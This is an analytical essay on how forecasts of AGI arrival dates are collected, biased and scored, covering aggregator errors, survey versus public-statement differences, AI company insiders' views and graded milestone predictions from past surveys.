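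The definition probably also explains why another summary of platform forecasts gives a much higher chance of AGI before 2030. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a selection of 123 forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, put that chance at 55%, while the February figures for Metaculus's main question imply roughly 30%. AI Digest's selection also gives AGI an 80% chance before 2039 and a 78% chance before 2040. These two figures are inconsistent, but separate questions with different forecasters can easily produce them.

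### AIMultiple's thousands of predictions

Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* describes an analysis of about 8,600 predictions from "scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs". AIMultiple published the analysis on a page that Cem Dilmegani, the firm's principal analyst, has expanded several times. The page's title put the number of predictions at 8,590 in May 2025, 9,800 in February 2026 and 10,000 in November 2026.

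Few of these are statements that someone chose to publish. In the May 2025 version, Dilmegani, in *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, gives three figures that add up exactly to the total:

| Source | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 5,288 | 61.6% |
| Metaculus forecasters | 3,290 | 38.3% |
| Named individuals | 12 | 0.1% |

The Metaculus figure is the sum of the participants in four questions, so someone who answered all four counts as four predictions. By November 2026 the number of named individuals had grown to 18, still less than 0.2% of the total.

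Many of the people counted as survey participants didn't predict a date for human-level AI either. In the February 2026 version, Dilmegani refers to eight surveys with "more than 4,900" participants, and the sizes given for them add up to 4,932. That total includes 550 people for Müller and Bostrom's poll, which is roughly how many they invited, but only 170 replied. It also includes all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI, of whom 1,714 contributed to the HLMI forecast. Together, these two surveys add 1,444 people, or 29% of the total, who didn't give the forecast that Dilmegani reports for them.

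The 2023 ESPAI accounts for 56% of those 4,932 people, so it would dominate any average weighted by headcount. Suppose the survey's date is 2047 and an analyst combines it with 300 separately sourced public statements. The combined average is about 2046 if the statements average 2035 and about 2050 if they average 2075, so a 40-year difference in the statements changes the result by only about four years.

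Dilmegani avoids the worst of this by plotting surveys, platforms and individuals separately. Within each category, the chart shows a weighted average for each year. But a large survey can still overwhelm a small one from the same year, and a mistake about a large survey can greatly distort the average. Until at least February 2026, Dilmegani gave the 2023 ESPAI date as 2040 instead of 2047. In an average of all eight surveys, weighted by size, this error would make the date about four years earlier. The wrong figure may have come from the half of respondents who answered fixed-probabilities questions, since their 50% year was 2040.

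Dilmegani had corrected the date by November, but other people had already copied the wrong one. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* repeats 2040 for the survey. It also presents the Metaculus median as the "median expert estimate", although The Decoder notes that the platform is open to anyone.

The May 2025 version also misdated a forecast. Dilmegani wrote that in 2020, 1,474 Metaculus participants had predicted general AI by 2030. The question opened in 2020, but the median forecast then was around 2070. It was 2030 in early 2025, when 1,499 people had answered. A chart that plotted the 2030 forecast at the year 2020 would hide a change of about 40 years.

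Mixing definitions of AGI can suggest a trend that may not exist. On AIMultiple's chart, scientists expected AGI in 2045 when asked in 2012, and in 2068 when asked in 2018. When a reader asked why scientists had become more pessimistic, Sıla Ermut, who co-wrote the page, replied that researchers had probably learned how difficult general intelligence is.

A simpler explanation is that the questions were different. The 2012 date fits Müller and Bostrom's poll, which asked about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human. The 2018 date matches Gruetzemacher and colleagues' result for AI that could do 99% of paid tasks. The same respondents gave 2043 for 90% of tasks, and using that date would have shown a two-year advance instead of a 23-year delay.

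The entries for named individuals also need checking. Dilmegani lists 2040 as the prediction of Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. In 2021 a reader pointed out that Winston seemed to be joking. Winston had said that people had been saying "20 years" for half a century, and that he was happy to say it too because it would eventually be true. Dilmegani agreed that the firm should have read the source more carefully and added that Winston found the date hard to estimate, but the entry still gives 2040.

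### Lists kept by hand

A person who reads each statement before adding it to a list can avoid some of these mistakes. Three such lists take different approaches. *Timeline of AI timelines* is a table that a contributor called Sebastian started, with entries from 1950 to November 2023. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, is part of a yearly series of posts on LessWrong. The 80,000 Hours review compares groups of forecasters and includes few individual statements.

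| | *Timeline of AI timelines* | *2025 in AI predictions* | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets in | No stated rule | A "convenience sample", with a preference for specific, near-term claims | Five groups with different kinds of expertise |
| Original wording | Some quotations, often through secondary sources | Quotations throughout | Mostly summaries |
| Revisions | A new row for each new prediction | A new post each year, plus corrections | Updated text, but an older summary table |
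| People who give no date | Year left blank | Placed under a year anyway | No individual entries |

The *Timeline of AI timelines* records changes of mind well. It lists Elon Musk's 2022 prediction of AGI by 2029 and his 2023 prediction of AI smarter than the smartest human by 2026 in separate rows, so readers can see that both the date and the predicted event changed. AIMultiple's page often omits this information. In February 2026, its entry for the futurist Ray Kurzweil gave 2045 and noted that he had revised this to 2032 in 2024. By November, the entry gave only 2045.

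Probabilities are a bigger problem for the *Timeline*, because it puts all dates in the same column, whatever their probability. Walsh's 2017 survey is listed as 2026, 2060, 2109 and 2118. The first is the non-experts' 10% year, and the others are 90% years for different groups. The table includes none of the survey's 50% years, so averaging the column would give a meaningless date. The entry for Holden Karnofsky is much better, because it includes the whole forecast: more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

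Bill Gates's row has no predicted year. In 2016 he said that human-level AI would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil thinks. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity, a period of extremely rapid change driven by machine intelligence, in 2045. Depending on which prediction Gates meant, the earliest date would be 2081 or 2161. Leaving the year blank is sensible, but it excludes a cautious prediction from any average.

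jessicata sorts quotations by year even when the speaker was vague. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, said that AI able to do any intellectual task was "decades away or longer", and is under 2045. Ranges generally go under their last year, so Ilya Sutskever's "five to twenty" years is also under 2045. Armstrong's midpoint rule for the MIRI dataset would have put it at 2037. Since the words are there, readers can disagree with the choice.

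Readers can also correct the list. One reader asked why a prediction by the research group Forethought was listed under 2035. jessicata had taken a claim about a century of progress in a decade to mean the next decade, but Forethought meant the decade after transformative AI arrives. jessicata replaced the quotation. A forecaster, testingthewaters, pointed out that a prediction in the list had not yet expired, and that it originally had a deadline of February 1, 2026 and a probability of about 75%.

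The main difficulty in the 80,000 Hours review is making the groups' forecasts comparable. The review uses the year by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance. This works for Metaculus and the surveys, but less well for the leaders of AI companies, whose 25% year is listed as 2026 with the note "unclear definition". The review's text says these leaders expect AGI in two to five years, so someone had to convert that range into a probability. The summary table is also out of date for Metaculus. It gives a 25% year of 2027, based on January 2025 figures, while the text gives 2029, based on figures from February 2026.

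Some lists also include grades for predictions that have come due. Grading a prediction requires a clear definition of the event. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers only 11 predictions, despite its title, but links each verdict to dated evidence. The yearly State of AI Report includes grades for its predictions from the year before. Its usual policy is to grade a prediction on all its conditions, but the 2026 edition ends with the prediction "AGI 2027", which has no definition or conditions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this prediction and contrasts it with LEAP's detailed test.

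### What an entry needs

Metaculus keeps pages of predictions by public figures, and its rules for them are a good starting point. Each prediction must come from the person, not a spokesperson. Each entry has a date and a source, and Metaculus prefers the original source when several news reports repeat the same claim.

A prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, shows why the original matters. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI*, a list by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives Hinton's forecast as 2028 to 2053. Dilmegani gives it as 5 to 20 years from 2023, which would end in 2043, and reproduces the post on X that it came from. A full entry for that post would look like this:

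| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Geoffrey Hinton |
| Date of statement | 2023 |
| Original source | Hinton's own account on X |
| Occasion | A reply to another user |
| Exact words | "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence" |
| Event | Apparently digital intelligence overtaking people; no test given |
| Date or range | 2028 to 2043 |
| Probability | None |
| Conditions | None stated |
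| Earlier or later predictions | "Now" implies an earlier one; PauseAI reports that Hinton once expected it to take until at least 2070 |
| Single year, if needed | 2035, the midpoint rounded down |
| Outcome | Open |

The event is the least certain field. Dilmegani describes the prediction as one about AGI, but Hinton then mentions the possibility of being wrong about "digital intelligence overtaking us". That phrase could mean matching people at most tasks or far surpassing them, and the two could happen years apart.

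The single year should always come with the rule that produced it. For Hinton's statement, Armstrong's rule gives 2035, while jessicata's usual practice would give 2043. AI Impacts would probably record two dates, with AI unlikely before 2028 and likely by 2043. A reader can work out all of these from Hinton's words, but can't recover his range or his lack of confidence from "2035" alone.

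## Who publishes timelines and how that shifts the dates

Even if a list recorded every statement as fully as Hinton's, its average could be misleading, because the people on it aren't a random sample of those with an opinion. For a prediction to reach a collection like the MIRI dataset, someone has to enter a relevant field, settle on a date and state it publicly. Then someone has to quote it, and a compiler has to find it. If people who expect AI soon are more likely to pass these steps, the average date in the collection will be earlier than the average among everyone with an opinion.

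### From a private view to an entry on a list

Experts' choice of field probably makes their predicted dates earlier. Optimists tend to enter AI research, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that researchers who think human-level AI is close are more likely to specialise in AGI. Both tendencies would make experts' dates earlier than those of equally well-informed people chosen at random, in surveys as much as in public statements.

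People who form a view about when AGI will arrive probably expect it sooner than people who don't. *Thoughts on short timelines*, an essay on expert opinion about AGI, points out that in the effective altruism community, people who expect AGI soon are much more likely to spend years thinking and talking about it. Someone who thinks it is three centuries away has little reason to work out whether it will take 280 years or 320.

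The effect of speaking publicly is less clear. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, people tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". This tendency should lead people to publish both very early and very late dates, with the balance depending on what their audience already thinks. If most readers expect human-level AI in the distant future, people have more reason to publish predictions that it is close.

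Worry more clearly shifts published predictions toward early dates, because people have more reason to warn others about something they expect soon. AI Impacts thinks publishers are probably also more interested in alarming claims.

Dataset compilers can add their own bias by recording "AI will arrive by this date" as a prediction but ignoring "AI will not arrive by this date". Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original MIRI dataset counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's.

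The dataset also contained several predictions of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers recorded only the first answer, so the date depends on the question rather than on what anyone believed. Leaving out the other two answers can make the dates too early, but they can also be too late, since people who expected AI in 20 years would have been recorded as saying 70.

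Someone who carefully collects published predictions can still miss people who had no reason to mention AI. AI Impacts imagines ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe a world with AI. If the other five don't mention it, all the dates collected will be before 2050.

Surveys should be less affected by selection that happens after people choose a field. People can respond without having a surprising opinion, and answering a questionnaire takes far less effort than writing a book. Most surveys are anonymous, so respondents have little chance of becoming known for their views. People can still decline to take part, a problem that Grace and colleagues tried to measure in ESPAI.

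### Surveys against public statements

If these filters matter, people who answer surveys should give later dates than similar people who volunteer a prediction. AI Impacts tested this by matching seven sets of survey answers with the most similar groups in its version of the MIRI dataset. It sorted people by hand into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others, then compared the medians. For statements it used the minPY (minimum probable year). AI Impacts reports these results:

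| Survey | Matching group | Median in statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Winter Intelligence | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | In range |
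| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | In range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts describes the difference as "on the order of a decade" in one place and as less than a decade in another. It also gives a range of zero to two decades and calls the comparison rough and non-rigorous, with no attempt to control for most variables. The four differences in the table average just under ten years, or about five and a half if the three surveys in range are counted as zero.

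The largest difference, for Bainbridge's survey, is the least reliable. AI Impacts compares his respondents with "others" whose median was 2062, but the same page also gives a median of 2101 for "others" since 2000. The 2062 median may be earlier because it includes three "others" from before 2000. Bainbridge reported his survey in 2005, so the statements since 2000 seem the better match, and the table uses medians since 2000 for AI and AGI researchers. Using 2101 would put Bainbridge's respondents 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later, and the four differences would average zero.

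Other problems probably make the difference look too small. Kruel's interviews are in both the MIRI dataset and the table, so his interviewees are partly compared with themselves. The 2056 for AI@50 is the earliest the median could be, because the middle voter chose "more than 50 years". A minPY can be later than the year a person has in mind, whereas most surveys asked for that year directly.

Judging by the table, surveys probably produce somewhat later dates than statements from similar people, but the difference could be close to zero or as much as two decades. Armstrong and Sotala also found later dates in survey data, but they compared mostly recent statements with Michie's survey from the early 1970s. AI Impacts considers those groups too far apart in time to show much about the effect of publishing.

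### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

The dates seem to depend more on which researchers make the predictions than on whether the predictions come from surveys or statements. In the MIRI dataset, the median date in statements made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. It was 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, though the last two groups had only six people each.

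Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers (11 of 13) gave earlier dates than the median of the 16 AI researchers. A colleague of Grace's quickly sorted people into the two groups, using his knowledge of the field and some web searches, and didn't think he had looked at their dates first. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions in earlier years, which could explain part of the gap.

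The gap also depends on which members of the two groups are compared, and AI Impacts puts it at anywhere from about five years to at least sixty. The two groups' medians are 18 years apart, while the AGI participants and most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey differed by ten.

One explanation for AGI researchers' earlier dates is that optimists choose to work on AGI. Suppose nine equally well-informed AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2025, 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2090 and 2120. The three with the earliest dates go into AGI research because they expect it to succeed soon. The median is then 2030 for AGI researchers and 2065 for the rest.

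This sorting doesn't bias a collection that includes all nine, which has a median of 2050. But if each AGI researcher publishes three predictions for every one that each of the others publishes, the median falls to 2035. Something similar may have happened in the MIRI dataset, where AGI researchers made 13 of the 29 statements from AI researchers since 2000, though they were surely a much smaller share of the field.

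The other main explanation is that AGI researchers know more. If human-level AI is close, the people trying to build it might see this before other AI researchers, who are further from the work. Grace adds a third possibility, the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take.

These explanations call for different responses. If AGI researchers know more, their dates deserve extra weight, but if they are optimists who chose a field to match, their dates need correcting. Grace considered whether the shapes of the curves could settle the matter:

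- The planning fallacy might shorten every AGI researcher's wait by the same proportion, for example by half.
- Self-selection would make AGI researchers' dates look like the early part of other AI researchers' dates.
- Better knowledge might produce a narrower band of dates, or rule out some dates that outsiders still consider plausible.

With so few people, all three explanations would produce similar graphs, and all roughly fit the data. Grace finds it hard to imagine that self-selection plays no part, which seems right but leaves open how large its effect is.

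AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias. That would be about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. This is reasonable if the outsiders are about right or too pessimistic, but it fails if both groups make the same mistake, which comparing them can't reveal. The limit for AI researchers in general also depends on dates predicted by very few outsiders.

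### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Some people suspect a more personal bias, known as the Maes–Garreau law, in which people predict that an exciting technology will arrive at about the latest date when they could still be alive to benefit from it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks about an exercise by Pattie Maes. Maes looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds into computers, and compared their predicted dates with the years in which they would turn 70. The two matched, but according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

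If the law applied to human-level AI, older people would predict shorter waits. A 30-year-old might predict 40 years and a 60-year-old 10, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. In the MIRI dataset the correlation is −0.017, which is practically zero.

Sotala also compared each predicted date with the year the person could expect to die, assuming a lifespan of 80 years. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* reports that 31 of 65 predictions put AI within the person's lifetime and 34 put it later. Counting only each person's first prediction, 19 were within their lifetime and 27 were later.

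The law also implies that predicted dates should cluster around the predictor's expected year of death. Only six of the 37 predictions that Sotala used for this test fell within five years of the expected death. Twenty-nine of the 37 fell between 41 years before it and 34 years after. An even spread of those 29 would put about four in the same 11-year window, so the six predictions show little clustering.

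Maes could still have been right about uploading. Uploading might let a person avoid death, which human-level AI wouldn't obviously do, so the motive for wishful thinking about AI is weaker. The test also doesn't rule out other kinds of wishful thinking. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

### Company leaders against LEAP's experts

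The MIRI dataset ends in 2012, so it can't show how the heads of today's AI companies shift the dates. They publicly predict far earlier dates than most surveyed experts do. The first four predictions below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the last from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| Leader | Date of statement | Predicted event | Predicted date |
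|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined | By 2030, with a probability of "~100%" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI is broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | "Probably" during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | "Maybe" in 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) |
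| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | In two to three years (2028 or 2029) |

The median LEAP expert in spring 2026 gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. Every date in the table is earlier than 2039.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey defines it as an affordable commercial product, while Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is arguably harder intellectually than LEAP's test, but a laboratory prototype could pass it.

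The comparison is also between public statements and survey answers. The leaders chose what to predict and when, only Musk gave a number for his confidence, and the institute picked these quotations as examples of aggressive predictions. It would be fairer to ask the leaders the LEAP questions in private.

Working in the AI industry doesn't alone seem to explain the early dates. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts on every question with a clear bearing on AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the groups largely expect similar futures.

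However, only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected much faster progress than the other 56, the group's median might not show it. The LEAP result is therefore good evidence about the industry in general but weak evidence about the companies whose leaders make the boldest predictions.

Leaders can also have motives besides selling a product. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He didn't say he chose an earlier date for effect, but his comment is a reason to expect that people who want society to prepare will stress the early end of their range.

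### Anthropic's staff and the US public

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees, not just its leaders, and compared them with 10,980 US adults surveyed by the polling firm Morning Consult and weighted to match the population. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the employees and 39% of the adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and that the adults' share rose to 44% in a September survey of 7,613 people. Sampling error alone would not normally produce a rise that large.

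Staff and the public largely agreed about current AI. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the survey, says that about a quarter of each group thought existing systems could design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But about 90% of staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, while at most 2% of staff did.

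Employees of an AI company expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, compared with 28% for US workers in general. The two groups differ in many ways, including their jobs and how much they use AI, but these differences explain only part of the gap. Among US workers in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI, the figure was 40%, which closes about a quarter of the gap.

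People who use AI tend to expect more from it. Respondents considered eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of the eight by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. This may be because using AI raises expectations, because people with higher expectations are more likely to use it, or both.

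Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the researchers interpret this to mean the groups have different experiences of AI rather than different theories of the labor market. This narrows the disagreement to what AI will be able to do, but doesn't show which group is right.

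### Commercial motive, private information and self-selection

AI companies need investors, so their leaders have a reason to name early dates. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes *The Economist* saying that some of the grandest claims may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The more sceptical ones said that the leading companies answer to investors instead of reviewers, and that this rewards exaggeration.

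This explains leaders' speeches better than the staff survey. One answer among 1,334 has almost no effect on a company's value, so an employee gains little by overstating what they believe. They may still believe something partly because their career depends on it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers it healthy to doubt companies' claims about their technology, especially before a stock market listing. But Conitzer also questions whether any company would advertise how much damage its product could do, and has the impression that many employees who warn about the risks are sincere. If they are, they are less likely to be exaggerating deliberately, though they could still be wrong.

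Private information could also explain the gap. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for using AI and often try models before release. TecnoAndroid objects that if this access explained the gap, the staff should also have rated current AI more highly than the public did.

The objection has some merit, but insiders may have better information about the speed of progress than about its current level. One researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what the models were like two and four years earlier and which arguments against further progress turned out to be wrong. Someone with that experience could agree with an outsider about today's AI and still expect much more progress by 2030.

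Self-selection could produce the same pattern without any private information. Some of the lab researchers in these interviews said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the leading companies. If sceptics stay behind, average views in academia and at the companies will diverge even if nobody changes their mind.

### Reasons to stay silent or give a later date

The gap between insiders and outsiders could also exist because outsiders are too cautious. Conitzer recalls that academics at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, disliked speculating about the future. Researchers had earned a bad reputation by promising too much before the "AI winters", when interest in the field collapsed, and had come to value rigorous results over predictions. Conitzer thinks academics are still somewhat more cautious than others, though they need to speculate less now that so much is possible.

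The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest this caution affects what people feel able to say. One academic said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics avoid such subjects for fear of losing funding. Another academic said scepticism is part of the culture, and people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so these remarks show that such pressures exist but not how common they are.

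Fear of ridicule could make a collection of predicted dates either too early or too late. If academics who expect AI soon keep quiet while their sceptical colleagues speak freely, the dates academics give will be too late. But if the whole subject seems disreputable, academics of all opinions will avoid it and leave most of the predicting to enthusiasts, which would make the overall collection too early. An anonymous survey should reduce the fear of ridicule, but it can't make up for years in which people had little encouragement to think about the question.

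### How to tell the explanations apart

Companies could test for self-selection by asking employees for their timelines on their first day and every year after that. If recruits already gave the same dates as long-serving staff, self-selection would be the most likely explanation. If their dates moved earlier after they joined, the cause would be inside the company, either information or the influence of colleagues.

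New model releases could help show whether the gap between insiders' and outsiders' predictions comes from private information or enthusiasm. Once a model is public, outsiders can see much of what insiders already knew, so a gap based on private information should narrow, at least for predictions about the next year or two. Insiders with useful information should also make more accurate short-term forecasts. If their forecasts were no more accurate and the gap stayed the same after every release, enthusiasm would be a better explanation.

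Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, according to IT之家. If that experience explains the staff's expectations, Americans who use AI in early 2028 as heavily as the staff did in August 2026 should give much the same answers. The public's five-point rise between August and September is in that direction, but one month is too short to show a trend.

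Researchers could measure the effect of commercial motives by comparing company leaders' public predictions with confidential forecasts that carry a prize for accuracy, or by checking whether leaders' dates become earlier before their companies raise money. Former employees are also useful because they have some inside knowledge and may have less to gain from optimism. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, most researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The former lab researchers were divided, but there were only four of them, and people who leave a company may have been less convinced to begin with.

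## How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2047, but the dates in some earlier forecasts have passed. Many people who gave dates for human-level AI also predicted nearer events, such as a machine winning at poker or proving a difficult theorem. They generally expected AI to improve at mathematics and coding more slowly than it did, and expected capable robots too soon. It is much harder to say what this implies for their dates for human-level AI.

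### What a passed date can show

If someone gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2025, neither outcome proves them wrong. Judging their accuracy takes many forecasts. If 20 unrelated events each have a 50% chance, about ten should happen by their dates, and fewer than six or more than 14 would happen only about 4% of the time. But AI milestones are related, since one advance in language models can bring forward milestones in essay writing, translation and coding together. A lopsided count is therefore weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it would be for unrelated events.

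A single outcome can still favor one forecaster over another. The 2016 ESPAI aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and therefore a 90% chance of not arriving, which is what happened. Someone who had put the chance of arrival at 50% would have given that outcome only a 50% chance, so the result favors ESPAI by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. This is a modest advantage, and it is almost no evidence about whether 2061 was a good estimate of the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving.

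Scoring only the predictions whose dates have passed also over-represents predictions of early dates, as happened with the failed predictions in the MIRI dataset. Suppose ten people in 2015 predict human-level AI for 2020, 2025, 2030 and so on up to 2065, and it arrives in 2042. Five of the predictions are too early and five too late. But anyone checking in 2026 could score only the first two, and would conclude that AI predictions are always too early.

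The AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks prominent public predictions, had settled five of its 12 entries by August 2026. It counted one as a hit, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and four as misses, all with deadlines between 2021 and 2025. Such a tally can make early forecasts look worse than late ones, because a sceptic who expected no such advances until 2050 has not yet had a deadline to miss.

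Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes two reasons he has since given. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and "never talked to people". About a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval in the US, so Hinton was closer to right about AI reading scans than about it replacing radiologists.

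### Milestones from the 2016 survey

ESPAI respondents have predicted when AI will be able to do dozens of narrower tasks, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the exact wording of the 2016 tasks. Respondents answered in May and June 2016, so a median of 3.6 years means about the start of 2020. Between 24 and 45 researchers answered each question below.

| Milestone | 50% date | What happened |
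|---|---|---|
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | Mid-2019 | Missed; people were still ahead |
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | Start of 2020 | Reached in 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Start of 2022 | Missed |
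| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", from video of the screen | Mid-2022 | Close in 2019, when AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players, but not from video |
| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with general-purpose robot hardware | Late 2024 | Missed |
| "Write an essay for a high-school history class" that earns high marks and gets past software that looks for copying | Start of 2026 | Reached by 2023 with GPT-4 |
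| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a mathematics contest for undergraduates | Early 2050 | Reached in 2025, when a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best human score was 90 |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | Late 2059 | Proofs reached in 2026; choosing the theorems is open to dispute |

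Six of the eight dates have passed. AI met two of those six milestones in time, or three with a generous reading of the StarCraft one. About half should be met by their 50% dates, so these forecasts were roughly right, if slightly too optimistic. The other two forecasts were much too late. AI reached the Putnam standard about 24 years before its 50% date and began proving publishable theorems about 33 years before. Scoring only the forecasts whose dates have passed would miss both errors until the 2050s.

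The eight milestones were hand-picked, so the pattern of errors matters more than the totals. Two of the three milestones that clearly took longer than forecast require a robot. Researchers surveyed in October 2023 thought that AI still couldn't fold laundry, but probably would within ten years. The two milestones that were reached furthest ahead of forecast are both in mathematics.

The theorem milestone is hard to grade because it requires AI to choose what to prove. MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a University of Michigan project, describes an AI-assisted breakthrough in May 2026 on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős, and a separate effort that settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. People had posed these problems, so a strict judge could say the milestone is still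 open, even though AI has done what most people would have called the hard part.

In 2023 AI Impacts added a milestone for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved such a problem. AI solved such a problem in 2026, so the 20-year gap would be right only if AI had become able to write a bestseller in 2006.

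### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Near the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest invited people to forecast the year's AI progress. It recruited mainly through posts on X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counts 421 forecasters. Of these, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far sooner than ESPAI's respondents. This was a self-selected group of enthusiasts and worriers, and they did rather well:

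| Question, for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
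| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made after it was about 10% too high.

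The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the companies' true revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Forecasters could optionally give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. They were reasonably calibrated on the five benchmarks, where 70% to 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but overconfident about revenue, where only 58% did.

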